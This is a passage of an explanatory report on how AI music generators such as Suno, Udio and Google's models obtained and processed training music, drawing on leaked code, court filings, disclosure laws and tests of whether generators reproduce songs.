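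Reisner told Planet Money that many artists are still surprised to learn that AI systems trained on their work. WNXP's *Thousands of independent musicians join lawsuits against AI companies* reports that the number of artists in two class actions, one against Suno and one against Udio, doubled within 72 hours of The Atlantic's investigation. Krystle Delgado, the lead lawyer, promised to search the companies' own data for the songs of everyone who signed up, which she can do only if the courts order the companies to hand it over. Her plan suggests that a match in AI Watchdog isn't enough evidence on its own.

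### Whether courts have seen the search results

Nialler9 says lawyers are already citing screenshots from the tool as supporting evidence in the existing lawsuits and in smaller class actions, but it names no case and the claim remains unconfirmed. OkayAfrica reported in July that the listings hadn't led the artists concerned to take legal action. That is consistent with WNXP's account if artists joined lawsuits that were already under way, but it doesn't support Nialler9's claim.

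Lawyers may prefer to cite evidence other than an AI Watchdog result. In a later lawsuit, filed in Massachusetts on 31 August, the songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians sued Suno over the use of their names and musical identities. The first twelve pages of their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) cite 404 Media for Suno's admission about its training data and Variety for the company's response to the July leak, but don't mention AI Watchdog. The plaintiffs also describe what Suno produced when someone typed in only a musician's name, which is evidence about Suno itself, while a screenshot from AI Watchdog would be evidence about a list.

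### The cost of being open

Peter Kirn, who wrote CDM's article, praises the investigation but worries that critics who look only at open datasets may punish the people who disclose what they collect. A company that keeps its collection secret won't appear in any search, so it avoids the anger of musicians who find their names.

The withdrawal of Sleeping-DISCO-9M gives his worry some support, because its makers had openly described how they built it. OkayAfrica points out that researchers who want to build open music models now have to use smaller or less varied sources. But the team had collected the data without musicians' permission. Publishing the method made this easier to discover, but the musicians' objections are just as reasonable. It is unfair, though, that companies with private collections have faced no comparable search.

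## How links and web pages become training audio

A developer who starts with a list of links still has to fetch the audio, label it and turn it into tokens before a model can learn from it. Companies seldom describe this work. The most detailed account is in the Munich judgment, which covers six songs, including "Forever Young", a 1984 hit by the German band Alphaville. Few other songs have such a well-established route into a music generator. According to *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*, a summary of the case by the law firm Reed Smith, neither side disputed that Suno's training dataset included all six.

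### Saving what YouTube only plays

A developer can take links from a published list or write software to search for songs. Suno wrote at least some of its own search software. Music Business Worldwide reports in *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals* that code a hacker took from the company included searches for a cappella versions of songs on YouTube, apparently to get vocals without instruments.

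Either way, the link leads only to a web page. As LG München I explains, YouTube has two addresses for each audio or video file. One is the visible address of the page where visitors can play the recording for free. The other, the address of the file itself, is hidden, and YouTube generates it with a complicated algorithm that changes often. This protection, called the rolling cipher, makes it hard to save permanent copies.

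During normal playback, the sound reaches the listener's device in pieces and isn't saved as a file the listener can keep. Stream ripping saves it as one. Van der Sar (2025), in *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*, reports that the RIAA, the trade body for American record labels, argues in another case that permission to watch a stream doesn't include the right to download a copy. Developers use tools that automate the ripping, and The Atlantic notes that some of these tools also get past logins and advertisements.

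Suno (2026) and Udio (2026) admit in their answers to record labels' lawsuits that they took training audio from YouTube. Suno says it used YT-DLP, a free downloading program. It repeated this on 20 October in its answer to a second lawsuit, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026).

It is less settled whether Suno circumvented the rolling cipher. LG München I treats the circumvention as fact. But F. Dennis Saylor IV, the judge in the labels' American case, wrote in August that it wasn't yet clear how the tools work and that they might reach the recordings by authorised means, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*. The answer affects one of the labels' legal claims, but it doesn't matter to a musician who only wants to know whether Suno copied a song, because the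 company ends up with the file either way.

### Labels, formats and splits

Once Suno had the audio of "Forever Young", it added metadata such as the title, genre and lyrics. A Suno spokesperson told 404 Media that the company doesn't use artist names as a category of training metadata. Some names could still get in, because YouTube video titles often include the performer's name.

Developers can also generate the descriptions automatically. Stamatiadis, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *Internet Archive Music Dataset (IAMD)*, report that they cut their 548,000 Creative Commons files into 4.1 million 30-second segments, about seven and a half per file, and used software to describe each one. A developer who counts segments will therefore report a far larger number than one who counts songs, for the same music.

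Files from different places also come in different formats and have to be made consistent for training. LG München I lists conversion, formatting, feature extraction and making spectrograms as examples of Suno's data preparation. Feature extraction means measuring properties of the sound, such as its loudness. A spectrogram charts the strength of each frequency over time, and a singer's held note appears as a set of horizontal lines.

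Some public datasets come with much of this work already done. In 2019 the music platform Jamendo and the Music Technology Group (MTG) at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona made the MTG-Jamendo dataset of about 55,600 songs. MTG supplies every song as an MP3 of the same quality. According to Jamendo's *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026), from a lawsuit against Suno that Jamendo later dropped, the dataset also has 195 tags for genre, instrument and mood, and ready-made splits.

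Developers split a collection into training, validation and test parts. They use the training part to adjust the model's parameters and the validation part to compare versions of the model during development. They keep the test part for measuring the finished model. According to LG München I, Suno used the six songs in preparing all three parts.

This leaves a small gap between copying a song and training on it, because a developer might copy a song and then use it only for testing. The gap is smaller still for a well-known song, which is likely to be in the collection several times. If a developer holds back a share h of the files at random, and the collection has n copies of a song, then

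P(no copy is in the training part) = hⁿ

If a developer holds back a tenth of the files from training, a song with one copy has a 10 per cent chance of being left out. A song with three copies, perhaps from an official video, a lyric video and a compilation, has a one in a thousand chance. The tenth is an invented figure, and this calculation doesn't apply if the developer keeps all copies of a song together.

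### Cutting sound into tokens

Suno then converted the labelled recordings into tokens. Each token represents a slice of 10 to 50 milliseconds and can encode how loud or bright the sound is, its tone colour, the balance of its frequencies and whether it seems to contain a voice. The system then replaced each token with a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects how closely the token is related to others.

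Tokens take up very little space. If a system cuts the audio into s slices per second and describes each slice with K codebooks of V entries, it needs

s × K × log₂ V bits per second

Suno hasn't published its settings. If, for example, each slice lasts 20 milliseconds (s = 50) and there are eight codebooks with 1,024 entries each, the system needs 50 × 8 × 10, or 4,000 bits per second. A single channel of CD-quality audio needs 705,600, about 176 times as many. At 4,000 bits per second, a song of three minutes and 24 seconds takes up roughly 100 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo.

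Suno told the Munich court that tokenisation loses information, so nobody could exactly reconstruct any part of the original recording from the tokens. This is right if "exactly" means every detail of the sound wave, but the lost detail doesn't show that the song is unrecognisable. An MP3 also permanently discards information, and listeners still easily recognise the song. Developers choose an encoder because its decoder can turn the tokens back into something close to the original.

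LG München I also found that Suno stored its training data as back-up copies. Other people can check such files as long as the company keeps them. Universal and Sony used Audible Magic, an audio-fingerprinting service, to identify 61,026 of their recordings in Suno's training data, according to Music Business Worldwide. The service matches a fingerprint, which is a compact summary of how a recording sounds, against a database of known recordings. A match is much stronger evidence than a listing in a public dataset, but musicians without a lawsuit have no access to the files.

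### What the leaked code recorded

The hacker gave 404 Media source code that appears to date from 2023 and 2024. Comments in one file listed the sizes of nine audio collections.

| Name in the code | Probable source | Hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ytm_tagged | YouTube Music, with tags | 152,162 | 39.9% |
| youtube_music | YouTube Music | 113,879 | 29.8% |
| pond5_music | Pond5, a stock music library | 62,117 | 16.3% |
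| imslp | International Music Score Library Project | 19,514 | 5.1% |
| genius_hq | Songs matched to the lyrics site Genius | 17,615 | 4.6% |
| deezer | Deezer, a streaming service | 12,287 | 3.2% |
| jamendo | Jamendo | 3,726 | 1.0% |
| free sound | Freesound, a library of sound clips | 410 | 0.1% |
| musescore_lyrics | MuseScore, a sheet-music site | 103 | less than 0.1% |

Another file recorded 2,013,545 clips from YouTube Music. If the two files describe the same collection at about the same time, the average length is

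113,879 × 60 / 2,013,545 ≈ 3.4 minutes

That is the length of a typical song, so most of the "clips" were probably complete recordings. LG München I also found that Suno trained on whole songs.

The collections from YouTube, Pond5, Genius and Deezer come to 358,060 hours, or about 41 years of continuous listening. The other four bring the total to 381,813 hours, just under 44 years. Both totals are accurate only if no song is in more than one collection, which is unlikely. If everything in youtube_music were also in ytm_tagged, the nine collections would hold only 267,934 hours, or about 31 years.

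The leaked collections hold between a third and a half as much music as LAION-DISCO-12M, which contains 91 years of music. But they can't be all of Suno's training data, because the company has admitted to using tens of millions of recordings. Even 20 million songs of 3.4 minutes each would last about 129 years, roughly three times the leaked total. However, Suno sometimes refers to tens of millions of "instances" of recordings, which might count some songs more than once.

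Some of the names in the code are hard to interpret. Genius, for example, doesn't host songs, though Apple Music subscribers can play them through its site. Suno may have taken lyrics from Genius and found the matching audio elsewhere, much as Sleeping-DISCO-9M did. 404 Media couldn't tell from the files how Suno obtained audio from sources other than YouTube.

The same uncertainty applies to Pond5 and Deezer. Both charge for access, and Suno had told an American court that it respected paywalls. Suno might have paid for access or collected free previews. Pond5 says it has 2.5 million music tracks, so 62,117 hours would be about three-quarters of the library if tracks average two minutes, or a little under half if they average 3.4 minutes.

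Suno was also collecting speech. According to Music Business Worldwide, the code used a directory called PodcastIndex to assemble about 420,000 podcasts, each with at least five half-hour episodes, and tried to download about a million hours of audio. That is more than twice the total for music. Speech might help a model pronounce lyrics clearly, but neither report gives Suno's reason or establishes whether it trained on the podcasts. A podcaster wouldn't find any sign of this in the four music datasets.

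A Suno spokesperson replied that the company had discovered a "limited security incident" in November 2025, which mainly involved "outdated source code that is no longer in use". This confirms that someone took Suno's code, and the spokesperson didn't dispute the figures. The code may well be outdated, but replacing the software that collected the data doesn't undo what a model learned from that data. Suno launched version 3 in March 2024, version 3.5 in May and version 4 in November. Code from 2023 and 2024 is therefore relevant evidence for those versions, though much weaker evidence for later models.

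### Which datasets came too late

Dates can rule out some of the public datasets, because a developer can't have used a list to find a song it downloaded before the list existed. Suno told the Munich court that it took the six disputed songs from YouTube between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024. LAION released LAION-DISCO-12M on 17 November 2024, at least four and a half months later. Suno must have found "Forever Young" some other way, unless someone gave it the list before publication, and there is no evidence of that.

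The period is Suno's own claim, made in its defence and recorded in the judgment. Suno had a reason to be specific about dates, because it was arguing that nobody had posted an objection to data mining on YouTube at the time. But the conclusion doesn't depend on that claim. GEMA's staff obtained their tracks from versions 3.5 and 4. Suno launched version 3.5 on 30 May 2024, more than five months before LAION's release, and version 4 only two days after it. Two days would hardly have been enough time to download 91 years of music, prepare it and train a model.

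The launch dates therefore rule out the list as a source for any song in the original training of those two versions, including the six in the case. The same test gives different results for other public datasets.

| Dataset | Published | Available by mid-2024? | Could it have led Suno to the six songs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free Music Archive | 2017 | Yes | No, because it supplies its own audio and Suno took the songs from YouTube |
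| MTG-Jamendo | 2019 | Yes | No, for the same reason |
| DISCO-10M | June 2023 | Yes | Possibly, because it links to YouTube |
| LAION-DISCO-12M | November 2024 | No | No |
| Sleeping-DISCO-9M | June 2025 | No | No |
| Fourth dataset | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

DISCO-10M passes the test, which shows only that Suno could have used it. None of the names 404 Media published from the code resembles "DISCO-10M". The dataset has 15.3 million entries, so it couldn't have supplied all of the tens of millions of recordings, assuming Suno's figure counts different songs.

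There is better evidence for MTG-Jamendo, though for other songs. Jamendo alleged in its June 2026 complaint that Suno had used this dataset, which it offers only for non-commercial research. Two weeks later, 404 Media reported that the leaked code listed 3,726 hours of music from Jamendo. Divided among the dataset's roughly 55,600 songs, that is

3,726 × 60 / 55,600 ≈ 4.0 minutes

which is a plausible average for complete songs. Jamendo's full catalogue has more than 500,000 tracks, and at four minutes each they would last over 33,000 hours. The leaked total is therefore about what Suno would have had if it had downloaded the public dataset and nothing else from Jamendo.

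The match could be a coincidence, since Suno might have collected a similar number of songs directly from Jamendo's site. That lawsuit won't settle the question. Jamendo withdrew it after six weeks without giving a reason, before Suno had filed an answer, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jamendo drops its copyright infringement lawsuit against Suno*.

### Public datasets as a guide to commercial training

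The size of a public dataset is a poor guide to whether companies use it. Of Reisner's four datasets, only the Free Music Archive dataset has known commercial users, and it is among the smallest. Like MTG-Jamendo, it includes the audio and useful descriptions. The large lists offer little more than YouTube links, and Ahmed and colleagues think developers have neglected them for that reason. A company that can search YouTube gains little from a list of links, but it would need a long time to reproduce tags that people have checked.

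The large lists are still useful for showing what a company could find. LAION and Suno both collected music from YouTube, so Suno could probably find the songs in LAION's list too. Suno could have trained on one of those songs without using the list. In that case, the song would be in both places because somebody put it on YouTube, and taking it off LAION's list would not remove it from Suno's data.

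Musicians can apply the date test to their own songs if they use the date the recording first appeared online, not just its official release date. A song that first went online in 2025 can't have been in the original training data for Suno's version 3.5 or 4, whatever AI Watchdog finds. For models released after November 2024, LAION's date doesn't rule anything out, so the answer depends on what the companies disclose or a court makes them hand over.

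## What companies have said about their training music

Most musicians can't inspect a company's files, so they have to rely on the company's statements about its training music. A statement's value as evidence depends on how specific it is and whether the company was legally required to make it.

Most of the statements that companies were legally required to make about their training music come from lawsuits. A defendant in a US federal court normally has to file an answer admitting or denying each allegation, or saying that it doesn't know enough to do either. If it doesn't deny a factual allegation, the court treats the allegation as admitted. A lawyer signs the answer and can face penalties for baseless denials. But an answer isn't sworn testimony, and the defendant doesn't have to address anything the other side hasn't alleged. Since January 2026, a California law has also required AI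 developers to publish notices about their training data.

| Company | Statement | Legal duty? | Most specific detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability AI | Paper on Stable Audio Open, 2024 | No | Individual songs |
| Google | Paper on MusicLM, 2023 | No | One named dataset and one unnamed |
| Google | Announcements about Lyria 3, 2026 | No | Material it "has a right to use" |
| Google | Request to dismiss a lawsuit, 2026 | Not yet required to admit or deny | None |
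| Suno | First answer to the record labels, 2024 | Yes | "Essentially all" good-quality music on the open internet |
| Suno | Answers to the labels, 2026 | Yes | YouTube |
| Suno | Californian notice | Yes | Users' content and licensed music |
| Udio | Answer to Sony, 2026 | Yes | YouTube |

Companies have described their training music most specifically in research papers they chose to publish. Researchers are expected to describe their data so that others can judge the results, while a company facing a lawsuit has good reason to reveal as little as it can.

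### What MusicLM learned from the Free Music Archive

The Atlantic connected Google to the Free Music Archive dataset. *MusicLM* (Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google system that generates music from a written description. The system combines several models, and Google trained only some of them on the archive's songs.

One of these is SoundStream, an encoder that does much the same job as EnCodec. It cuts each second of sound into 50 slices and describes each slice with 12 codebooks, which makes 600 tokens a second. The other, w2v-BERT, supplies the information for another 25 tokens a second, called semantic tokens, which track slower features such as rhythm and melody.

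Neither model can write a song. MusicLM leaves that to a series of transformers, which predict the semantic tokens first and the detailed audio tokens afterwards:

p(Sₜ | S₁ … Sₜ₋₁, M), then p(Aₜ | A₁ … Aₜ₋₁, S, M)

Here S stands for the semantic tokens, A for the audio tokens, and M for a summary of what the music should be like. Google trained the transformers on five million audio clips, totaling 280,000 hours of music. The clips averaged 3.4 minutes, so most were probably whole songs, but each training example was a random cut of 30 seconds or less. The collection has about 47 times as many items as the Free Music Archive dataset. The paper doesn't give the collection's name or source.

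In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers kept the semantic tokens fixed and ran the later steps several times. The tracks tended to share a genre, a rhythm and part of the main melody, but differed in details such as reverb and sometimes in their instruments. The transformer that chooses the semantic tokens was trained on the larger, unnamed collection, so MusicLM probably learned to compose mostly from that collection, while the archive's music mainly helped it represent sound. A melody from the archive is unlikely to turn up in a MusicLM track unless the song was also in the larger collection, which nobody outside Google can check.

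### The model trained on 44 million tracks

When The Atlantic compared the four datasets with those behind commercial generators, its example from Google was a 2022 model that doesn't generate music.

The model, MuLan, matches music with words. To train it, Huang, Jansen and colleagues (*MuLan*, 2022) took a 30-second clip from each of 50 million internet music videos, starting 30 seconds in, which is why the tracks average 30 seconds. They discarded any clip that was less than half music, leaving about 44 million.

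One part of MuLan turns a clip into 128 numbers, and another does the same for text. Training adjusts both so that a clip's numbers end up close to the numbers for its own text and far from the numbers for other clips' text. The text came from video titles, tags, descriptions and comments, and from the titles of 171 million playlists. The tags included artists' names, so MuLan could have learned roughly what some of those artists sound like.

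MuLan supplies the summary M in MusicLM. It summarised each recording during training, and it summarises each request a user types. MuLan's 44 million training clips therefore affected how MusicLM interprets words, even though Google trained MusicLM's transformers on a collection it described separately.

The Atlantic was right that the public lists are large enough to matter, but it compared them with the wrong model. The five million clips Google used to train an actual music generator would have been a better comparison. They total about 32 years of audio, and LAION-DISCO-12M links to 91 years, nearly three times as much.

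### Lyria 3 and the right to use music

Google has revealed less about its newer generator, Lyria 3, which it launched in its Gemini app on 18 February 2026. Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3* (2026), a short technical summary, states that the company trained the model on audio with text captions, removed duplicates and filtered the data. It gives no source or quantity for the data, whereas the MusicLM researchers had named a dataset and given a number of hours three years earlier.

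A later blog post, Google's *Lyria 3 Pro*, adds that the company used material that it and YouTube have a right to use under "our terms of service, partner agreements, and applicable law." The terms of service point to music that people upload to YouTube, and the partner agreements to deals with companies such as record labels. "Applicable law" could cover almost any recording, because a company that considers training to be fair use will think the law lets it use whatever recordings it can get.

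Music Business Worldwide's *Google just launched Lyria 3* cites a January 2024 Billboard report that Google had trained earlier music models on copyrighted recordings before approaching the rightsholders. Given that report, "a right to use" may not mean that Google asked first.

A group of independent musicians sued Google over Lyria 3 in March 2026. Google asked the court to dismiss the case on 8 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Google moves to dismiss indie artists' Lyria 3 AI training lawsuit*. It mainly argued that the musicians had licensed their music to YouTube and its affiliates, including Google, when they uploaded it. Google also called the claim that it had trained on their particular songs an "unsupported hypothesis".

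Google's argument makes it more likely that the company trained on music from YouTube, because it has now twice pointed to YouTube's terms as a source of its rights. Peter Kirn of CDM took the argument as confirmation, but Google doesn't have to admit or deny the training unless its request for dismissal fails. When deciding such a request, a court generally assumes that the factual allegations are true, and the defendant argues that it should win anyway. Kirn suggests that musicians could search YouTube Music for likely training material, and for Lyria 3 that's a better guide than AI Watchdog.

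Kirn also reports that Google's Magenta team told him it had used stock audio and MIDI files, which store notes rather than sound, for a different model, Magenta RealTime 2. The team was speaking informally, but it did name the kinds of material used, which Google has not done for Lyria 3.

### Stability AI's list of songs

A musician can find out for certain whether one model, Stable Audio Open, was trained on their music. Stability AI trained it on 486,492 recordings, according to its 2024 paper. Of these, 13,874 came from the Free Music Archive and the rest from Freesound. The archive recordings are equivalent in number to about 13 per cent of the dataset that Reisner found.

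The company accepted only recordings licensed under CC BY, CC0 (which gives up the owner's rights as far as possible) or Sampling+ (an older licence that lets people reuse parts of a work). An artist who licensed a song only for non-commercial use, or ruled out altered versions, can therefore be fairly sure that Stability AI didn't take it from the archive for this model. The company then checked for songs that the uploader had no right to license.

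Stability AI also published files crediting the recordings, partly because CC BY requires credit. An artist can search these files for a particular song. A match is direct evidence of training, but only for Stable Audio Open.

### What Suno has admitted

Before the labels sued, one of Suno's co-founders described its training data online as a "mix of proprietary and public data". Suno was more specific in its answer to the lawsuit, referring to "essentially all" music of "reasonable quality" and to tens of millions of recordings. AI Law Wiki's *UMG Recordings Inc v Suno Inc* dates that answer to 1 August 2024.

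The two descriptions don't fit together well. YouTube Music alone advertises more than 100 million songs, so a company with tens of millions of recordings either left out a lot of music or used a strict standard for "reasonable quality". The discrepancy matters little for a famous song, but for a song with a few hundred plays, the statement is good though far from conclusive evidence that the company trained on it.

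Suno named YouTube in its 2026 answers but still didn't confirm individual songs. In October, it told the court it lacked knowledge about who owned the 60,202 recordings in the labels' second lawsuit, according to PayAuthors. When Reisner asked the company about its training data, a spokesperson didn't acknowledge any specific tracks either.

The labels found their recordings by inspecting Suno's files. Suno's *Statement in Support of Motion for Impoundment* (2026), a request to keep information out of the public record, describes the rules for these inspections. The labels' lawyers have to work in a secure room on computers without internet access, and with few exceptions they can't take copies of the data away.

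Suno wanted to hide the total number of audio files. It argued that competitors could use the number to measure their models against Suno's and to work out how Suno trains its models. The labels didn't oppose the request, but Inner City Press, a news outlet, did. Suno repeated the request in June, according to *Suno seeks impoundment of total number of audio files* (2026), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog about AI lawsuits.

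The company didn't ask to hide the names of the recordings that the labels had found, so artists signed to Universal or Sony may be able to find their songs in the lists attached to the labels' public court filings. Independent musicians have no equivalent list.

### Udio's sealed number

Udio's most useful statement is also an answer to a lawsuit. Udio filed it on 29 April 2026, after a judge refused to dismiss Sony's case, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Udio admits to using music from YouTube videos as training data* (2026). Udio admitted that it "obtained audio data from YouTube for use as training data," as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*. It described the quantity only as "massive amounts of data".

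Sony's lawyers learned the number of audio files when they gained access to Udio's data. On 22 May, Sony asked to add 30,442 recordings to the case and put the total number of files in its proposed new complaint. Udio asked the court to keep that total secret, while leaving the names of the recordings public. Udio (2026) called the total the "alleged volume of audio files", so it didn't concede to the judge that the number was right.

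The judge, Alvin Hellerstein, first approved the secrecy. He cancelled his order on 3 June and invited both sides to argue the point, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music urges court to reject Udio's bid*. Sony Music argued in its *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Udio's Motion* (2026) that a single total reveals nothing about how Udio built its models, and that the public has an especially strong right to see a complaint because it starts the lawsuit.

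Hellerstein then refused to add the recordings, as MLex's *US judge rejects Sony's request to expand AI copyright case against Udio* (2026) reported on 30 June. The case stayed at 333 works. The refusal probably weakened Sony's argument for making the sealed number public, because the complaint containing it never took effect. The number doesn't appear to have been released since, and it's unclear whether the court ever ruled on the seal.

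Udio's fear of competitors seems exaggerated. A rival would learn far more from the kinds of music in the dataset, or from the way Udio labels it, than from the number of files. The total would be of some use to musicians, though. Suppose that Udio had collected N different songs more or less at random from the M songs on YouTube. Then, for a song about which nothing else is known,

P(Udio used the song) ≈ N / M

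If N were 10 million and M were 100 million, the chance would be 10 per cent. Both figures are invented, and popular songs would have a better chance than obscure ones. But musicians could still use the result as the "odds before" in the calculation for an AI Watchdog search, which they now have to guess.

Sony sued Udio again in July (Moon, 2026, *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*). In its complaint, Sony Music (2026) blames Udio's secrecy for the small number of recordings in the first case, calling them a "minuscule, illustrative fraction" of what Udio copied. A new judge in the first case has ordered Udio to hand over a sample of its prompt and output logs by 18 December (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs*). The logs record what users typed and what the generator produced, so they may show whether Udio copies songs in its output,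 but they won't show how large its dataset is.

### California's disclosure law

AB 2013 requires developers who offer generative AI to Californians to publish information about their training data. The governor signed it in September 2024, and developers had until 1 January 2026 to comply, according to Foley's *I Build Generative AI Technology* (2024), a law firm's guide. The law covers generators that produce only music, because it counts audio as generative AI output.

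The law requires a developer to describe its datasets in general terms, but not to list the songs in them. According to Goodwin (2025), another law firm, the required details include the number of items, the dates of collection, and whether the material is copyrighted, licensed or in the public domain. Perkins Coie says the law's sponsor, Jacqui Irwin, wanted consumers to be able to judge and compare AI systems. That takes much less detail than a musician would need to find one recording.

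Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure* shows how little a company can reveal under these rules. Suno reports more than 100 million music files in its training data. It lists its main sources as users' content, records of users' activity and "certain other licensed content", but doesn't name the licensors. On copyright, it says the audio and video "may be" in the public domain, open source or protected, which is true of any recording.

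The notice also doesn't mention YouTube or the open internet, although Suno has admitted in court that it trained on music from both. Most likely, Suno rewrote the notice for newer models. In July 2026, a spokesperson said that Suno had disclosed training on "publicly available music files" from third-party websites, according to MusicRadar's *Suno scraped millions of songs from YouTube, Deezer and stock music libraries*. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* reported that the company launched its v6 models in September and says it trained them from scratch on different data, including music licensed from its partners and data from users. Anyone who relies on one of these notices should save a copy, because the company can replace it with one about its latest models, and the older version may be the one that mentions their music.

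"Users' content" may also include the tracks people have generated with Suno. Suno writes that the volume of its data is consistent with the number of these tracks, and that it uses synthetic data, meaning data made by AI. Together, these statements suggest that the newer models learned partly from the output of older ones. If so, a song that Suno took from YouTube in 2023 could still influence v6 through tracks made by an earlier model that learned from it, even if the original recording is no longer in the dataset. *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Universal and Sony argue v6 still depends indirectly on unlicensed music. Suno's notice is consistent with their claim but doesn't prove it.

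In a separate notice for its text-to-speech models, *CA AB 2013 Disclosure (Text to Speech)*, Suno says it trained them on millions of public audio files from the open internet. This may explain why the leaked code tried to download so many podcasts. Suno also says it respected all paywalls and passwords, but that assurance covers the speech models, not the music models.

Notices from Udio and ElevenLabs, if they exist, are hard to find. ElevenLabs, best known for synthetic voices, also sells a music generator. In an announcement carried by Business Wire, the music publisher Kobalt described ElevenLabs as "committed to sourcing data directly from rightsholders." Kobalt is one of ElevenLabs' business partners, so it had an interest in praising the company. It also did not say that ElevenLabs licensed all its training music.

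### The EU summary and music-only models

The European Union's AI Act could produce more useful information, though probably not about most music generators. Article 53 requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. Under the template the European Commission published in July 2025, a company has to name the large public datasets it used and the internet domains it collected the most data from, but it doesn't have to list individual works.

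If a generator's developer filled in the template honestly, musicians could learn whether the developer had used LAION-DISCO-12M, which Reisner couldn't establish for any company. The list of domains would be less helpful, because YouTube would probably be near the top, and Suno and Udio have already admitted to using it.

But the duty applies only to general-purpose models, which the Act defines as ones that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission's guidelines, also from July 2025, suggest two signs of such a model: it took more than 10²³ calculations to train, and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video. Music isn't listed, and although someone could argue that sung lyrics are language in audio form, a model that only makes songs would still have trouble meeting the Act's broader definition. Such a model probably falls outside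 the duty, unless regulators or a court take a wider view.

Some music models may also be too small. A common estimate of training effort is

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Each of MusicLM's transformers has 430 million parameters, and together they predict 625 tokens for every second of music. One training pass through 280,000 hours of music would therefore take about 1.6 × 10²¹ calculations, and Google would have needed around 60 passes to reach the threshold. Commercial generators may be much larger, but their developers haven't published the figures.

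Google offers Lyria 3 in the Gemini app, alongside general-purpose models that do come under Article 53. Lyria 3 is a separate model, so a training-data summary for one of those models wouldn't have to cover the music Lyria was trained on.

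## Testing whether a generator reproduces a song

Anyone can test what a generator produces without access to the company's files. The tester requests music that might bring out a particular song, compares the result with the original, and tries to rule out other explanations for any likeness. A convincing match shows the model can reproduce the song, and usually means it learned from some version of it. But the output can resemble the original because the two share words, because the request revealed too much about the song, or by chance.

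### The record labels' exhibits

The major record labels ran tests like this before suing Suno and Udio in June 2024. Neither company would say which songs it had trained on, so the labels wrote prompts describing famous recordings by decade, genre, subject and type of singer. They then gave the courts dozens of the resulting tracks.

The Atlantic printed the request behind a Suno track titled "Thriller". It lists genres such as post-disco and funk, along with "famous male singer and dancer, king of pop, falsetto". The request doesn't name Michael Jackson, but it includes his nickname and the word "thriller", so most people could guess the song. This is a fair way to test whether Suno can reproduce "Thriller" at all, but it's little help in estimating how often someone who just wants a funk song would get Jackson's. When Reisner asked Suno about the lawsuit's examples, a spokesperson pointed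 him to an executive's post saying that reproductions of training data "should not happen."

UMG Recordings' *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the labels' updated case against Suno, still relies on the 2024 tests. It counts 29 generated tracks that resemble Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode", ten each for "Rock Around the Clock" and "Great Balls of Fire", and six for "The Thrill Is Gone". The labels don't say how many requests they made, so these counts don't show how often Suno produces a track that resembles one of the songs.

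To show the likeness, the labels wrote out both melodies in musical notation and moved them into the same key. They marked notes in red if both pitch and rhythm agreed, and in orange if only one did. Changing the key is reasonable, because people recognise a tune whether someone sings it high or low. Some of their other choices were more lenient. They counted a note as the same pitch even if Suno had switched it between major and minor. They also matched the first line of Suno's "The Thrill Is Gone" with the third time B.B. King sings it, and testers who can choose which parts to compare will find more matches.

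The words in these tracks don't prove that the generator reproduced a song, because the labels supplied them. 404 Media's *Listen to the AI-Generated Ripoff Songs That Got Udio and Suno Sued* describes a track from the Udio case with the whole first verse of Green Day's "American Idiot", followed by a chorus of "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog", which the testers presumably typed in themselves.

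The labels argue that such close similarity "would be impossible" if Suno hadn't trained on their recordings, which Suno denies. The labels' claim is too strong because a matching melody could have come from another singer. King's 1969 recording of "The Thrill Is Gone" is a cover of a 1951 song by Roy Hawkins.

A producer tag is a better clue that a generator was trained on the original recordings. Some producers put this short signature, often a spoken name, at the start of their tracks. One Suno track opens with the tag of the producer CashMoneyAP, although the request didn't mention him. Typed lyrics don't explain the tag, and a cover version probably wouldn't include it. But the tag appears on many recordings, so it doesn't identify a particular one.

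Suno and Udio also objected that the labels hadn't claimed that any output was an identical version of a song, according to Crowell & Moring's *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges to AI Music Suits*. That standard is too strict for a test of reproduction, since a track with a new singer and new instruments can still have unmistakably the same melody. The labels aren't currently claiming that the tracks themselves infringe their rights. They offer the tracks as evidence of training, but the matches that fingerprinting found in Suno's files are now better evidence of that. The tracks still help show what Suno can reproduce.

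### GEMA's 338 attempts

GEMA ran a more controlled experiment for its case in Munich. Its staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, title and a style label into Suno versions 3.5 and 4. They gave no instructions about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement, and they repeated each request word for word. LG München I reported 338 attempts, which could have produced up to 676 tracks because Suno returns two per request.

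| Song | Style label | Attempts | Tracks (up to) | Share of matches if only the submitted track counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager (German pop) | 176 | 352 | 0.3% |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 124 | 248 | 0.4% |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, disco, electronic, soul, funk | 14 | 28 | 3.6% |
| "Forever Young" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 12 | 24 | 4.2% |
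| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 | 16 | 6.3% |
| "Mambo No. 5" | Latino pop | 4 | 8 | 12.5% |

GEMA submitted one track for each song and told the court that it had picked the most striking one and that the other attempts had also led to copying. If so, the real shares are higher than those in the last column, but nobody can work them out without hearing the other tracks.

Picking the best track can make a rare event look common. If each track has a probability p of being a close match, the chance of getting at least one from n tracks is

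P(at least one match) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

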